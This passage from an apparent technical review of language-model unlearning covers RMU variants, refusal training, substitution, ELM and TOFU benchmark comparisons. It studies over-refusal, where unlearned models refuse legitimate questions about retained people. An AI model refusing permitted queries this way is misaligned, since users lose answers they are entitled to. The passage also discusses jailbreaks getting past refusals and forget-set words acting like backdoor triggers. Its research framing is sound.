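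RR trains on harmful replies, aiming to prevent harmful behaviour rather than to remove knowledge of a subject. For models that already refuse harmful requests, Zou and colleagues deleted the request and kept only the reply, so that the model would learn to break down once a jailbreak had got past the refusal. Across direct requests and nine kinds of attack, RR cut the average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with almost no loss of general ability.

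Those tests measure compliance, so they do not show whether the model still has the knowledge behind the harmful replies. RR does disrupt the output even though its loss ignores the length of the states, which suggests that abnormally long states are not essential to how RMU works. This evidence is indirect, because RR does not stop the states from growing.

### Forget-set words in harmless questions

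Since RMU trains on every token of the forget text, a model may learn to react to individual words rather than to hazardous subjects. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* by replacing one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP forget set. For example, a question about which part of a cell produces energy might offer the nucleus, the ribosome, the mitochondrion and SARS-CoV-2. The right answer is unchanged, and the new option is easy to rule out.

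Compared with the original model, accuracy on the altered questions fell by 19% under RMU, 30% under Adaptive RMU and 21% under a variant that adds a random vector to the original state. These losses are relative, so a 19% drop takes a score of 58 to about 47. Methods that don't target representations also have this weakness, with accuracy falling by an average of 43% across six combinations of NPO, SimNPO or DPO with a retain loss.

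Dang and colleagues compare the forget-set word to a backdoor trigger, a word that an attacker has trained a model to misbehave on. In unlearning, the forget loss ties the word to a disrupted state, although nobody plants the trigger deliberately. In their tests, accuracy on the altered questions also tended to fall as $c$ or $\beta$ rose. Forgetting at deeper layers requires larger values, so Dang and colleagues recommend unlearning at an early layer.

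Their remedy, random noise augmentation, adds a small random vector $\delta$ to the original model's states on retained text. For RMU, the retain loss then becomes

$$\big\|h(x;\theta)-\big(h(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})+\delta\big)\big\|_2^2$$

This recovered 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU and over 80% for the other two representation methods, while ordinary WMDP and MMLU scores stayed stable.

The theory behind the remedy is weaker than these results. Let $\eta$ be the variance of the disturbance from the forget-set word, $\nu$ the variance of the added noise, and $r$ the size of the loss gradient with the word divided by its size without it. Dang and colleagues derive an approximate probability that the noise cancels the word's effect:

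$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1+r}\right)$$

With $\eta=\nu$ and $r=1$, this is 0.35, and it cannot exceed one half. The formula also implies that more noise always helps, but in the experiments too much noise lowered accuracy again. Averaged over many draws of $\delta$, the noisy retain loss equals the ordinary retain loss plus a constant, so the noise does not change the training objective on average. Its benefit for RMU must therefore come from the variation it adds to individual steps.

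### Side effects of the chosen direction

Li and colleagues concluded that the target's direction mattered little for forgetting. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether it affects anything else. They started from the hypothesis that a model represents a concept such as truthfulness as a single direction in its hidden states. To find that direction, they trained a classifier to separate true answers from false ones by their hidden states, then used its weights, scaled to length 1, as a concept vector $v$.

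In one version of their method, the target for each forget-text state is the original state plus $cv$. In another, it is the original state with its component along $v$ reduced or removed. After unlearning on WMDP with each version, they tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA column gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer.

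| Model | Target on forget text | TruthfulQA | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None (original model) | 39.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | Random vector added | 38.4 | 25.6 | 55.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | Truth vector added | 44.9 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | Truth component removed | 26.1 | 32.9 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | None (original model) | 28.2 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Random vector added | 28.6 | 25.5 | 53.6 |
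| Mistral-7B | Truth vector added | 34.1 | 25.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Truth component removed | 24.1 | 29.7 | 50.2 |

The truth vector and the random vector produced similar forgetting, but only the truth vector clearly improved the model's truthfulness. Part of that gain may be specific to TruthfulQA, because the classifier was trained on half of the benchmark's questions.

The side effects can also be harmful. With a vector pointing from negative to positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B's accuracy at recognizing negative film reviews fell from 82.5% to 43.9%, whereas it fell to 77.1% with a random vector. A developer removing virology knowledge could therefore unintentionally distort an unrelated skill. Developers could also use this effect to choose how the model behaves, as Gu and colleagues do in ReVa, which uses a refusal direction as the target.

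A random vector is safer because it is unlikely to line up with any given concept. Dang and colleagues prove that in a space of $d$ dimensions, the inner product of a random unit vector and a concept vector exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size with probability at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

For Zephyr-7B's 4,096 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is less than three in a billion. The proof assumes that every direction is equally likely, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the original RMU, whose vector has only positive entries. Two vectors drawn that way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

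### Disturbing only some features

RMU sets a target for every entry of the hidden state, including entries that matter for harmless text. Chen and colleagues designed selective representation misdirection (SRMU) to concentrate on the entries most closely tied to the forget set. They average the hidden states over forget text to get $v_f$ and over retain text to get $v_r$, then compute an importance score for each entry. One of their three formulas is

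$$I=\log\left(1+\frac{v_f}{v_r+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. An entry scores highly if it is much more active on forget text than on retain text. They rescale the scores so that the highest is 1, then multiply each by a random sign and a constant $c$ to get the target. With scores of 1 and 0.1, signs of − and +, and $c=10$, the target is (−10, 1).

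As written, this loss also changes unimportant entries. An entry with a score of zero gets a target of zero rather than its original value, so on forget text the loss pushes it toward zero. The method is selective only about which entries become large.

With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU scored 27.2% on WMDP and 57.1% on MMLU, compared with 28.4% and 56.9% for RMU. The WMDP gap is little more than sampling error on a test of about 3,300 questions, and Adaptive RMU scored slightly lower on WMDP than SRMU. SRMU is mainly designed for retain sets that resemble the forget set. Chen and colleagues took retain text from the same fields as the forget set, so that it shared 21% of its individual words with the forget set in biology and 28% in cybersecurity. They report that SRMU still worked at this level of overlap, while the earlier methods collapsed.

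*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) selects directions instead of single entries of the hidden state. Its variant of RMU removes the dominant directions of variation from each state before computing the forget loss, because changes along those directions are easy to reverse.

### Matching the objective to what is removed

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* that no single objective suits every kind of removal. They compare dangerous knowledge and toxic language, which earlier studies suggest models represent differently.

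For dangerous knowledge, they keep RMU's random target but measure only the angle between it and the model's activation $h$, with a forget loss of $1-\cos(h,u)$. The constant $c$, which scales the target's length, therefore cancels out. They reason that direction matters more than length, the reverse of what Li and colleagues concluded. They also adjust the weight of the retain loss automatically during training.

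For toxicity, an RMU-like loss reduced toxic output by only 2–3%. They therefore trained a separate classifier at each of nine layers to find the direction that marks toxic text there. These directions differed considerably between layers, so one vector could not serve for the whole model. If $w_i$ is the toxicity direction at layer $i$ and $h_i$ the state of the text's last token there, the forget loss is

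$$\sum_i\big(h_i\cdot w_i\big)^2$$

It is zero when every state is at right angles to its layer's toxicity direction. This objective reduced toxic output by 6–24%.

Atil and colleagues score each model by multiplying a measure of forgetting by its MMLU accuracy, adjusted for guessing. A model with 60% accuracy on MMLU could score at most 0.47, even if it forgot everything it should.

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Angle-based RMU |
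|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

On dangerous knowledge, RMU achieved a clear gain only on Mistral-7B, which Zephyr-7B was built from, so its strong early results may depend partly on the choice of model. The two scores of zero indicate that general ability fell to about the level of guessing. The angle-based loss removes the need to tune $c$, but it evidently does not prevent collapse. The case for a separate objective is stronger for toxicity. There, the nine-layer method had the best score on all four models, although it beat the original model by only 0.02 or 0.03 on three of them.

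## Targeted unlearning by training refusals

Refusal training gives the model a version of "I don't know" to learn as the answer to each forget-set question.

### IDK fine-tuning

Later papers use the name IDK fine-tuning for the simple version that Maini and colleagues introduced with TOFU. Its forget loss is ordinary cross-entropy on a refusal $y'$ from their list of 100, such as "I'm not sure" or "That's a mystery to me as well":

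$$\ell_f^{\text{IDK}}=-\log p(y'\mid x;\theta)$$

IDK+GD adds cross-entropy on the retain set to the IDK loss. Neither term can fall below zero, so training cannot lower the loss indefinitely, whereas under gradient ascent it can.

The forget loss doesn't include the true answer. Training lowers that answer's probability only by making refusals more likely, since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Refusals displace the true answer mostly at the first word. The recorded answer about Maren Oduya's mother begins with "Her", while most of the refusals begin with "I" or "That". If training raises the combined probability of "I" and "That" to 0.95, "Her" can have at most 0.05, and the user will nearly always get a refusal.

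However, the refusal examples never contain the words "Her mother was a", so the loss does not directly lower the probability of "lighthouse" after them. If someone starts the model's reply with those words, the model may still complete the sentence correctly.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) addresses this weakness with JensUn++, which cuts the original answer at a random point and trains the model to switch to a refusal there. For example, the training data would include "Her mother was a" followed by a refusal. JensUn++ also trains the model to predict the first refusal token at every position before the cut, so each of those positions contributes to the forgetting.

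Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also reveal the fact in the reasoning. *R-TOFU* (2025) compares several ways of placing the refusal. On the task of forgetting 1% of the authors, the best version trained the model on reasoning that plausibly ends in uncertainty. It scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.56 for refusing in the final answer and 0.48 for a flat refusal inside the reasoning. *R-TOFU* attributes the gain to blocking the steps a model could otherwise use to reconstruct the forgotten fact.

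### DPO with refusals

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from which NPO derives, becomes a targeted method when the refusal $y'$ is the preferred answer and the recorded answer $y$ is the rejected one. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_f^{\text{DPO}}=w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x;\theta)-\nabla_\theta\log p(y'\mid x;\theta)\big],\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+\rho^{\beta}}$$

where

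$$\rho=\frac{p(y'\mid x;\theta)\,/\,p(y'\mid x;\theta_{\text{ref}})}{p(y\mid x;\theta)\,/\,p(y\mid x;\theta_{\text{ref}})}$$

A training step therefore lowers the probability of the true answer and raises the probability of the refusal. At the start of training, $\rho=1$ and the weight $w$ is one half.

The weight depends on the contrast between the two answers, so it can shrink before the model has forgotten anything. Suppose the original model gave a particular refusal a probability of $10^{-11}$, and training raises this to 0.1. If the true answer is still as likely as before, $\rho$ is now $10^{10}$. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the push against the true answer has lost most of its strength.

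DPO therefore doesn't reliably suppress the true answer more than IDK does. In TOFU runs by Yuan and colleagues, the tokens of the true answers kept an average probability of 0.84 after DPO+GD and 0.72 after IDK+GD on the 1% task. On the 5% task, they kept 0.49 after DPO+GD and 0.60 after IDK+GD. Maini and colleagues tried DPO but found it unstable and difficult to optimize, so they used the simpler IDK loss.

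### How over-refusal arises

A question about Oduya's mother and one about Tobias Renck's mother differ only in the name. When a model learns to refuse the first, it can easily learn to refuse any question about a novelist's family. Maini and colleagues point out that machine learning normally tries to make models generalize, whereas forgetting one author requires changing the model's answers about that author while changing its answers about anyone else as little as possible. They warn that unlearning biographies can make a model answer questions about Barack Obama incorrectly.

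The retain loss should prevent this, but Yuan and colleagues argue that the usual choices have the wrong objective. Cross-entropy and KL terms are meant to preserve the probability of the correct answer about Renck, but neither explicitly lowers the probability of a refusal.

Cross-entropy penalizes refusals indirectly, because a model that is about to refuse gives the first word of the correct answer a low probability. This penalty can be weak because Maini and colleagues define the loss as an average over the answer's tokens. If the first of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.05, its loss is about 3.0, but it adds only 0.15 to the average. Refusals tend to be shorter than the recorded answers, so their first word has more weight in the forget loss.

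On the 5% task, Yuan and colleagues found that IDK+GD reduced the average ROUGE overlap with the true answers to about 0.01 on both the forget and retain sets, because the model was refusing nearly everything. Yet the tokens of the true answers still had an average probability of 0.60 on the forget set and 0.74 on the retain set. Gradient ascent with the same retain loss cut both to nearly zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that targeted training has little effect on the probability of the original answers and mainly makes refusals more likely.

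That conclusion needs a qualification, because their score measures each token's probability given the preceding words of the correct answer. If the first token of a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.78, the average is 0.74, but the probability that the model produces the whole answer unaided is less than one in ten thousand. The score therefore suggests that the model can still continue the answer, even though it rarely begins it.

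Over-refusal can be much milder than this. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains a model to give a single fixed refusal, "No idea", then tests it on 400 retained questions close to the forgotten topics, each in its original wording and nine paraphrases. Of the 4,000 answers, about 3.4% were refusals and another 0.8% repeated fragments of a refusal. The combined rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The training retain set included these 400 questions, so the rate could be higher for neighbouring questions that it left out.

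The balance between the losses also changes during training. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* uses a retain loss that compares the model with the original one. The two models give the same outputs at the start, so this loss has almost no gradient, while the forget loss has a large one. The refusals can therefore spread before the retain loss begins to counteract them. JensUn++ adjusts the relative weights of the two losses during training.

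### Answer preservation

Yuan and colleagues designed the answer preservation (AP) loss to address over-refusal directly. For each retained question, it compares the correct answer $y$ with a refusal $y'$ from the same list that the forget loss uses:

$$\ell_r^{\text{AP}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p(y'\mid x;\theta)}{p(y\mid x;\theta)}\right)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p(y'\mid x;\theta)}{p(y\mid x;\theta)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

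The loss is close to zero when the answer about Renck is much more likely than the refusal, and it grows as the refusal catches up. It resembles DPO with the roles reversed, but it needs no reference model. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_r^{\text{AP}}=W\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(y'\mid x;\theta)-\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big],\qquad W=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p(y\mid x;\theta)}{p(y'\mid x;\theta)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

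A training step therefore makes the refusal less likely and the correct answer more likely. With $\beta=1$, the weight is 0.01 if the correct answer is 99 times as likely as the refusal. It rises to 0.5 if training on Oduya makes the two equally likely, and to 0.99 if the refusal becomes 99 times as likely as the correct answer. So training most strongly protects the retained questions that the model is closest to refusing.

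Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the weight changes much more gradually. A ratio of 99 then gives a weight of 0.39, and the weight falls to 0.01 only when the correct answer is about $10^{20}$ times as likely as the refusal. Ratios this large are possible because the probabilities are for whole sentences. With the smaller $\beta$, the loss starts to protect an answer long before the model is about to refuse.

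IDK+AP, which combines the two losses, preserved utility on TOFU tasks where IDK+GD lost almost all of it. Since both losses use the same refusals, the model has to use the question to decide whether to answer or refuse. But the AP loss covers only the questions in the retain set. It also depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the answer and the refusal, so it does not hold the correct answer's probability at its original level.

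### Replacing facts with invented ones

A targeted method doesn't have to produce refusals. Zhang and colleagues describe a general forget loss that trains the model on any "uninformed" response, either a refusal or plausible but made-up information. In the example, the developer could train the model to say that Oduya's mother was a schoolteacher.

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used substitution to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. For each token in the books, they wanted a generic prediction, one that a model unfamiliar with the books would make. They therefore aimed to approximate the retrained model, even though they specified what the unlearned model should output.

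The generic predictions came from combining two techniques. In the first, GPT-4 listed expressions peculiar to the books and suggested a replacement for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry", producing a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. The original model's predictions on the text with these replacements became provisional targets for the unaltered text.

They also trained a copy of the model further on the books. If this extra training raises a token's logit, the token is probably specific to Harry Potter. They lowered the logits of such tokens with the formula

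$$z_{\text{generic}}=z_{\text{base}}-\alpha\max\big(0,\;z_{\text{reinforced}}-z_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $z_{\text{base}}$ comes from the original model reading the altered text, $z_{\text{reinforced}}$ comes from the further-trained copy, and $\alpha=5$. Suppose "Ron" has a logit of 10 in the original model and 12 in the copy, while "her" has 6 and 5. The formula cuts "Ron" to 0 and leaves "her" at 6, so "her" becomes the training target.

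Simply swapping names would teach the model inconsistencies. In a passage where Harry introduces himself, for example, it would learn to complete "Hi, my name is" with "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich reduced these inconsistencies by leaving each name out of the loss after its first appearance and by lowering the logits of replacements already used in the passage.

The final training took about one GPU-hour. The probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 0.22 to practically zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director.

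Substitution can also produce false statements about real people. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) gives examples from the same unlearned model, which attributed *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* to Chris Moriarty, denied that J.K. Rowling wrote the series and, in another answer, denied that the series exists. These answers contradict one another, and the first two take away a living author's credit for her work.

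The method may also be hard to apply to other subjects. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that the books' distinctive names probably helped, and that non-fiction has fewer such terms and more abstract ideas. "Quidditch" is easy to replace, but the individual words in instructions for growing a virus have no obvious harmless equivalents.

### Imitating a novice

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which also contrasts a more knowledgeable version of the model with a less knowledgeable one. ELM creates both versions by prompting, so it needs no dictionary or further-trained copy.

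For a text about bioweapons, ELM computes the original model's next-token predictions three times: with no added prompt, with a prompt $c_-$ that presents the writer as an expert, and with a prompt $c_+$ that presents the writer as a novice. It combines them into a target distribution:

$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

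The fraction is large for tokens that a novice would be more likely to write than an expert, and $\eta$ sets how strongly it counts. Suppose the next token is either a technical term or a vague word, with these probabilities:

| Prediction | Technical term | Vague word |
|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Expert prompt | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Novice prompt | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Target at $\eta=1$ | 0.09 | 0.91 |

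The target gives the technical term a lower probability than the novice prompt does, because ELM moves the model away from the expert prompt's predictions as well as toward the novice prompt's.

Training moves the new model's predictions toward this target on the forget set and keeps them close to the original predictions on the retain set. ELM trains only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights. Gandikota and colleagues place them in the early layers. Smaller models are also trained on passages generated from the target distribution, because they otherwise tend to become incoherent. The two largest models tested, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did not need this step.

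On Zephyr-7B, ELM reduced WMDP accuracy from 64.4% to 29.7% in biology and from 44.3% to 27.2% in cybersecurity, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. Gandikota and colleagues also measured how unpredictable the text that each unlearned model wrote in response to hazardous prompts was to another language model, with lower scores suggesting more fluent text. ELM scored 10.9 on Zephyr-7B and RMU scored 24.8, but RMU had the lower score on both of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, so the claim that ELM is more fluent doesn't hold for every model. However, RMU also caused much less forgetting in those two models, and repetitive text can score well on this measure.

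Fan and colleagues place ELM in the rejection-based family because the novice prompt steers the model towards "refusal-like outputs". This classification is debatable because Gandikota and colleagues want fluent alternative text that the model would not classify as showing the forgotten knowledge, and their main loss includes no refusals. A novice might admit ignorance, but might also guess or change the subject. Like maximum entropy, ELM specifies a probability for each next token without specifying an answer, but its target produces readable text. In practice, ELM is closer to Eldan and Russinovich's substitution method than to IDK fine-tuning.

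### Does a refusal remove knowledge or hide it?

A major advantage of refusals is that the developer knows roughly what a user will read and can check in advance that the wording is acceptable. The user also learns that no answer is available, whereas someone who reads that Oduya's mother was a schoolteacher has no sign that anything is wrong. Yuan and colleagues recommend that a model either avoid generating content about the forgotten subject or openly show ignorance of it.

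Critics object that a refusal is weak evidence of what the model has forgotten. A model can fully minimize the IDK loss by always declining to state a fact it still stores. Maini and colleagues themselves ask how anyone could tell whether information is no longer extractable from a model that consistently abstains. They also compare unlearning with safety training, which they believe changes a model just enough to alter its responses to certain prompts without removing the underlying information.

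This objection is especially serious for hazardous knowledge, because a jailbreak that bypasses a model's ordinary safety refusals may bypass these refusals too.

A refusal can also be misleading. TOFU's list includes "That hasn't been included in my training data", which is false for an unlearned model. Other entries, such as "I'm not sure I can help with that", avoid this problem. If a model answers questions about hundreds of obscure novelists but refuses every question about Oduya, a user may also suspect that she asked to be removed.

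Defenders of refusal training can reply that other unlearning methods may also leave knowledge hidden in the model. A model that gives false or garbled answers may still store the fact, even if it assigns the true answer a low probability. Yuan and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning fits the right to be forgotten better than filters do, because it changes the weights and doesn't keep the original ones. But refusal training may not remove the fact from the weights it changes.

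The importance of the difference depends on who can use the model and how. If strangers can reach it only through a chat service, a consistent refusal may give Oduya most of the privacy she wants. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can begin the model's reply with "Her mother was a" or fine-tune the refusals away, so her privacy depends on whether the fact was actually removed.

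## Both paradigms tested on fictitious authors and real people

Yuan and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted methods on the same models and scored them the same way. They tested the methods on removing knowledge of fictitious authors, first in a single request and then in a series of requests, and finally on removing knowledge of real people whom a model already knew about. Two of the methods, ME+GD and IDK+AP, were their own.

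### What the scores measure

ROUGE recall can miss damage to a model because it only checks whether the words of the reference answer appear in the output. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, one model correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then wrote "work" over and over, and still scored 1. Yuan and colleagues therefore supplemented ROUGE, probability and the truth ratio with three other scores.

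Token entropy detects repetition. If an output has $N$ tokens and the $i$-th distinct token makes up a share $f_i$ of them, then

$$\text{TE}=\frac{-\sum_i f_i\log_2 f_i}{\log_2 N}$$

An eight-token answer without repeats scores 1. If five of the eight tokens are "work", the score is 0.52, and if all eight are, it is 0.

Cosine similarity measures drift in meaning. A separate model converts the outputs from before and after unlearning into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values counted as zero. The score drops when a model answers correctly but then adds invented material.

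The entailment score measures factual agreement. A language-inference model checks whether one sentence implies another, and the score is the share of answers that pass. On the TOFU retain set, an output passes if the true answer implies it, so it may not add anything false. On the forget set, an output passes if it implies the true answer, which means the fact has leaked.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of all six scores on the retained authors, the real authors and the world facts. Forget efficacy is 1 minus the arithmetic mean of five of those scores on the forget set. Yuan and colleagues left out the sixth, token entropy, because untargeted methods may produce random text. Forget efficacy therefore does not penalize gibberish.

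### One request

The single-request experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat and five epochs of unlearning. Each cell gives model utility, then forget efficacy.

| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA+GD | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.00, 0.88 | 0.56, 0.93 |
| GA+KL | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.00, 0.93 | 0.00, 0.90 |
| NPO+GD | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.69 | 0.56, 0.77 |
| ME+GD | 0.73, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.93 | 0.74, 0.95 |
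| DPO+GD | 0.76, 0.53 | 0.00, 0.82 | 0.00, 0.80 |
| IDK+GD | 0.67, 0.77 | 0.00, 0.80 | 0.06, 0.76 |
| IDK+AP | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.74 |

On the 1% task, every method left a usable model, and the main weakness was that the methods forgot too little. On the 5% task, gradient ascent and the older refusal methods destroyed the model's utility. Only ME+GD and IDK+AP kept the model's utility nearly constant throughout.

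The larger tasks also involve more training. With batches of 32, five epochs take roughly 6 updates on the 1% task, 31 on the 5% task and 62 on the 10% task. This may explain why GA+GD had no utility at 5% but recovered to 0.56 at 10%. Once the forgotten answers are close to zero probability, further updates let the retain loss repair some of the damage. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar but limited recovery when they trained longer on the 5% task. Longer training did not raise NPO's forget efficacy, since its updates shrink as an answer becomes less likely.

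Over-refusal spread well beyond the neighbour set. At 5%, IDK+GD had a ROUGE score of zero even on world facts, and DPO+GD scored 0.27. Replacing DPO's retain loss with answer preservation (AP) raised its utility from zero to 0.72 at 5% and 0.70 at 10%. The AP loss therefore seems to account for most of IDK+AP's stability. But DPO+AP had a forget efficacy of only about 0.5, well below IDK+AP's.

IDK+AP's combined utility score hardly changed between the 1% and 10% tasks, but its scores on the retained authors dropped. Entailment fell from 0.92 to 0.63 and ROUGE from 0.88 to 0.71. Higher probability and truth-ratio scores on real authors partly offset these drops. ME+GD's entailment score on the retained authors rose from 0.63 to 0.78, so on the 10% task, the largest, it preserved answers about them better than IDK+AP did.

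Some of the collapses depend on how the developer updates the model. When Yuan and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, DPO+GD and IDK+GD kept a utility of at least 0.69 on the 5% task, but IDK+GD produced almost no forgetting (forget efficacy 0.26). ME+GD and IDK+AP still gave the best balance between utility and forgetting on the 5% and 10% tasks.

### Why the same model can pass one test and fail another

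The five scores behind forget efficacy show what separates the methods on the 10% task. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Forget-set score | NPO+GD | ME+GD | IDK+AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the true answer | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Truth-ratio score | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Entailment | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
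| Forget efficacy | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

ME+GD and IDK+AP are almost equal on the three scores based on the text the model writes. Nearly all of the gap comes from probability and the truth ratio, which reflect what the model might still produce if it did not refuse. A reader who cares only about the visible answer has little reason to prefer ME+GD on this evidence, and would probably rather read IDK+AP's refusal.

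NPO is penalized for a different reason, which is that it tends to write fluent sentences on the right subject. When asked which books the fictitious author Takashi Nakamura wrote, the NPO+GD model misspelled his name and listed two correct titles and two invented ones. The correct titles are a leak, but NPO would also lose marks for a completely invented list, because the list would share the reference's wording and resemble the model's answer before unlearning.

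NPO did very well on forget quality, which measures how closely a model resembles the retrained one, and the retrained model also writes plausible guesses. On the 1% task, NPO+GD's forget quality rose from 0.27 to 0.92 between the fourth and ninth epochs, but its ROUGE and entailment scores barely changed, so the text became no safer.

A model scores higher on forget efficacy when it fails to match the true answer, even where a retrained model would match it by guessing. One part of the metric, the truth-ratio score, is best when true and false answers are equally likely, as they should be for a model that never learned the facts. The other four parts improve as the output moves away from the true answer. NPO can therefore be the better method for a developer who promised to imitate retraining, but the worse one if the promise was not to disclose anything.

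*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports forget quality, a p-value, below 10⁻⁸ for both IDK and ME+GD on the 5% task. This is consistent with the difference between the two measures but only weakly supports it, because such a small p-value doesn't distinguish forgetting too much from forgetting too little.

### Repeated requests

For the second experiment, Yuan and colleagues extended TOFU by removing its fictitious authors in stages, using all the data not yet forgotten as the retain set at each stage. They ran one series that removed 1% of the authors ten times, one that removed 5% at a time, and one that removed 10% nine times, which left only a tenth of the data.

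In the 1% series, GA, NPO and DPO each lost almost all utility at some point. NPO collapsed within a few requests, though it had not done so after a single removal of 10%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the reference model. NPO's weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen relative to the reference model, which is the model at the start of the current request. From the second request onwards, that is the model produced by the previous request.

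Suppose Tobias Renck asks for erasure after Maren Oduya and several others. Removing their data has already damaged the model's answers about him, making one a million times less likely than it was originally. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO's weight on that answer would start at 0.40 if the original model were the reference, but it starts at 1 when the damaged model is the reference, because the ratio is then 1. Every request therefore begins with nearly full-strength gradient ascent, and the damage accumulates.

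The remedy is to use the original model as the reference for every request. This kept NPO's utility stable, although below that of ME+GD and IDK+AP. But the developer would have to keep a copy of the model that retains information about everyone who asked to be removed. Yuan and colleagues consider this a privacy risk and a violation of the right to be forgotten.

ME+GD kept its utility in all three series. IDK+AP did so in the 1% series but declined towards the end of the other two, and its utility was almost zero once 90% of the data had been unlearned. It could still answer questions about the remaining fictitious authors. The drop came from questions about real authors and world facts, which the retain set did not cover directly.

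By the ninth removal, the retain set had shrunk from 3,600 question-answer pairs to 400. Yuan and colleagues suggest that with so few examples, the model can easily make each correct answer much more likely than a refusal. The AP loss then provides little gradient, while the IDK loss keeps training the model to refuse, and these refusals spread to other questions.

To test this, they added random examples from Alpaca, an unrelated collection of instructions and answers, to keep the retain set at 2,000 examples. This largely prevented the late decline. The method requires the developer to find suitable extra data, and the experiment doesn't show how much is enough or what it should contain. The extra examples are also general questions, so they may have helped simply by giving the model practice at answering them.

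A flat target does not guarantee stability under repeated unlearning requests. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested four successive removals from MUSE's news articles with BLADE, which uses the clamped entropy loss, and PDU, which flattens the model's logits. BLADE's combined score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55, while PDU's started at 0.58 but fell to 0.02 after two removals. They attribute BLADE's stability to its limits on damage to retained knowledge as well as its bounded loss.

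### Real people

The model learned about the fictitious authors in TOFU during a short, recent round of fine-tuning. Real people are a harder case, because the model learned about them from an unknown number of documents during its original training. Liu and colleagues (2024) had identified people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew well and written 20 questions about each. Yuan and colleagues chose 20 of these people to forget and 40 others as neighbours. They used 20 of the neighbours as the retain set and the other 20 only for testing.

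The developer in this experiment has no original training text, so the forget set consisted of the model's own answers to the questions. For example, when asked about the film director Dario Argento's nationality, the model also gave his profession and birthplace. The forget scores then used a shorter reference, "Dario Argento is Italian", to test whether the forgetting extended beyond the exact text in the forget set.

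The table adds three general tests: TriviaQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

| Method | Model utility | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51.1% | 75.5% | 36.1% |
| GA+GD | 0.24 | 0.90 | 7.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| NPO+GD | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.0% | 69.3% | 34.2% |
| ME+GD | 0.49 | 0.93 | 48.5% | 69.5% | 31.2% |
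| DPO+GD | 0.00 | 0.86 | 8.6% | 72.5% | 31.8% |
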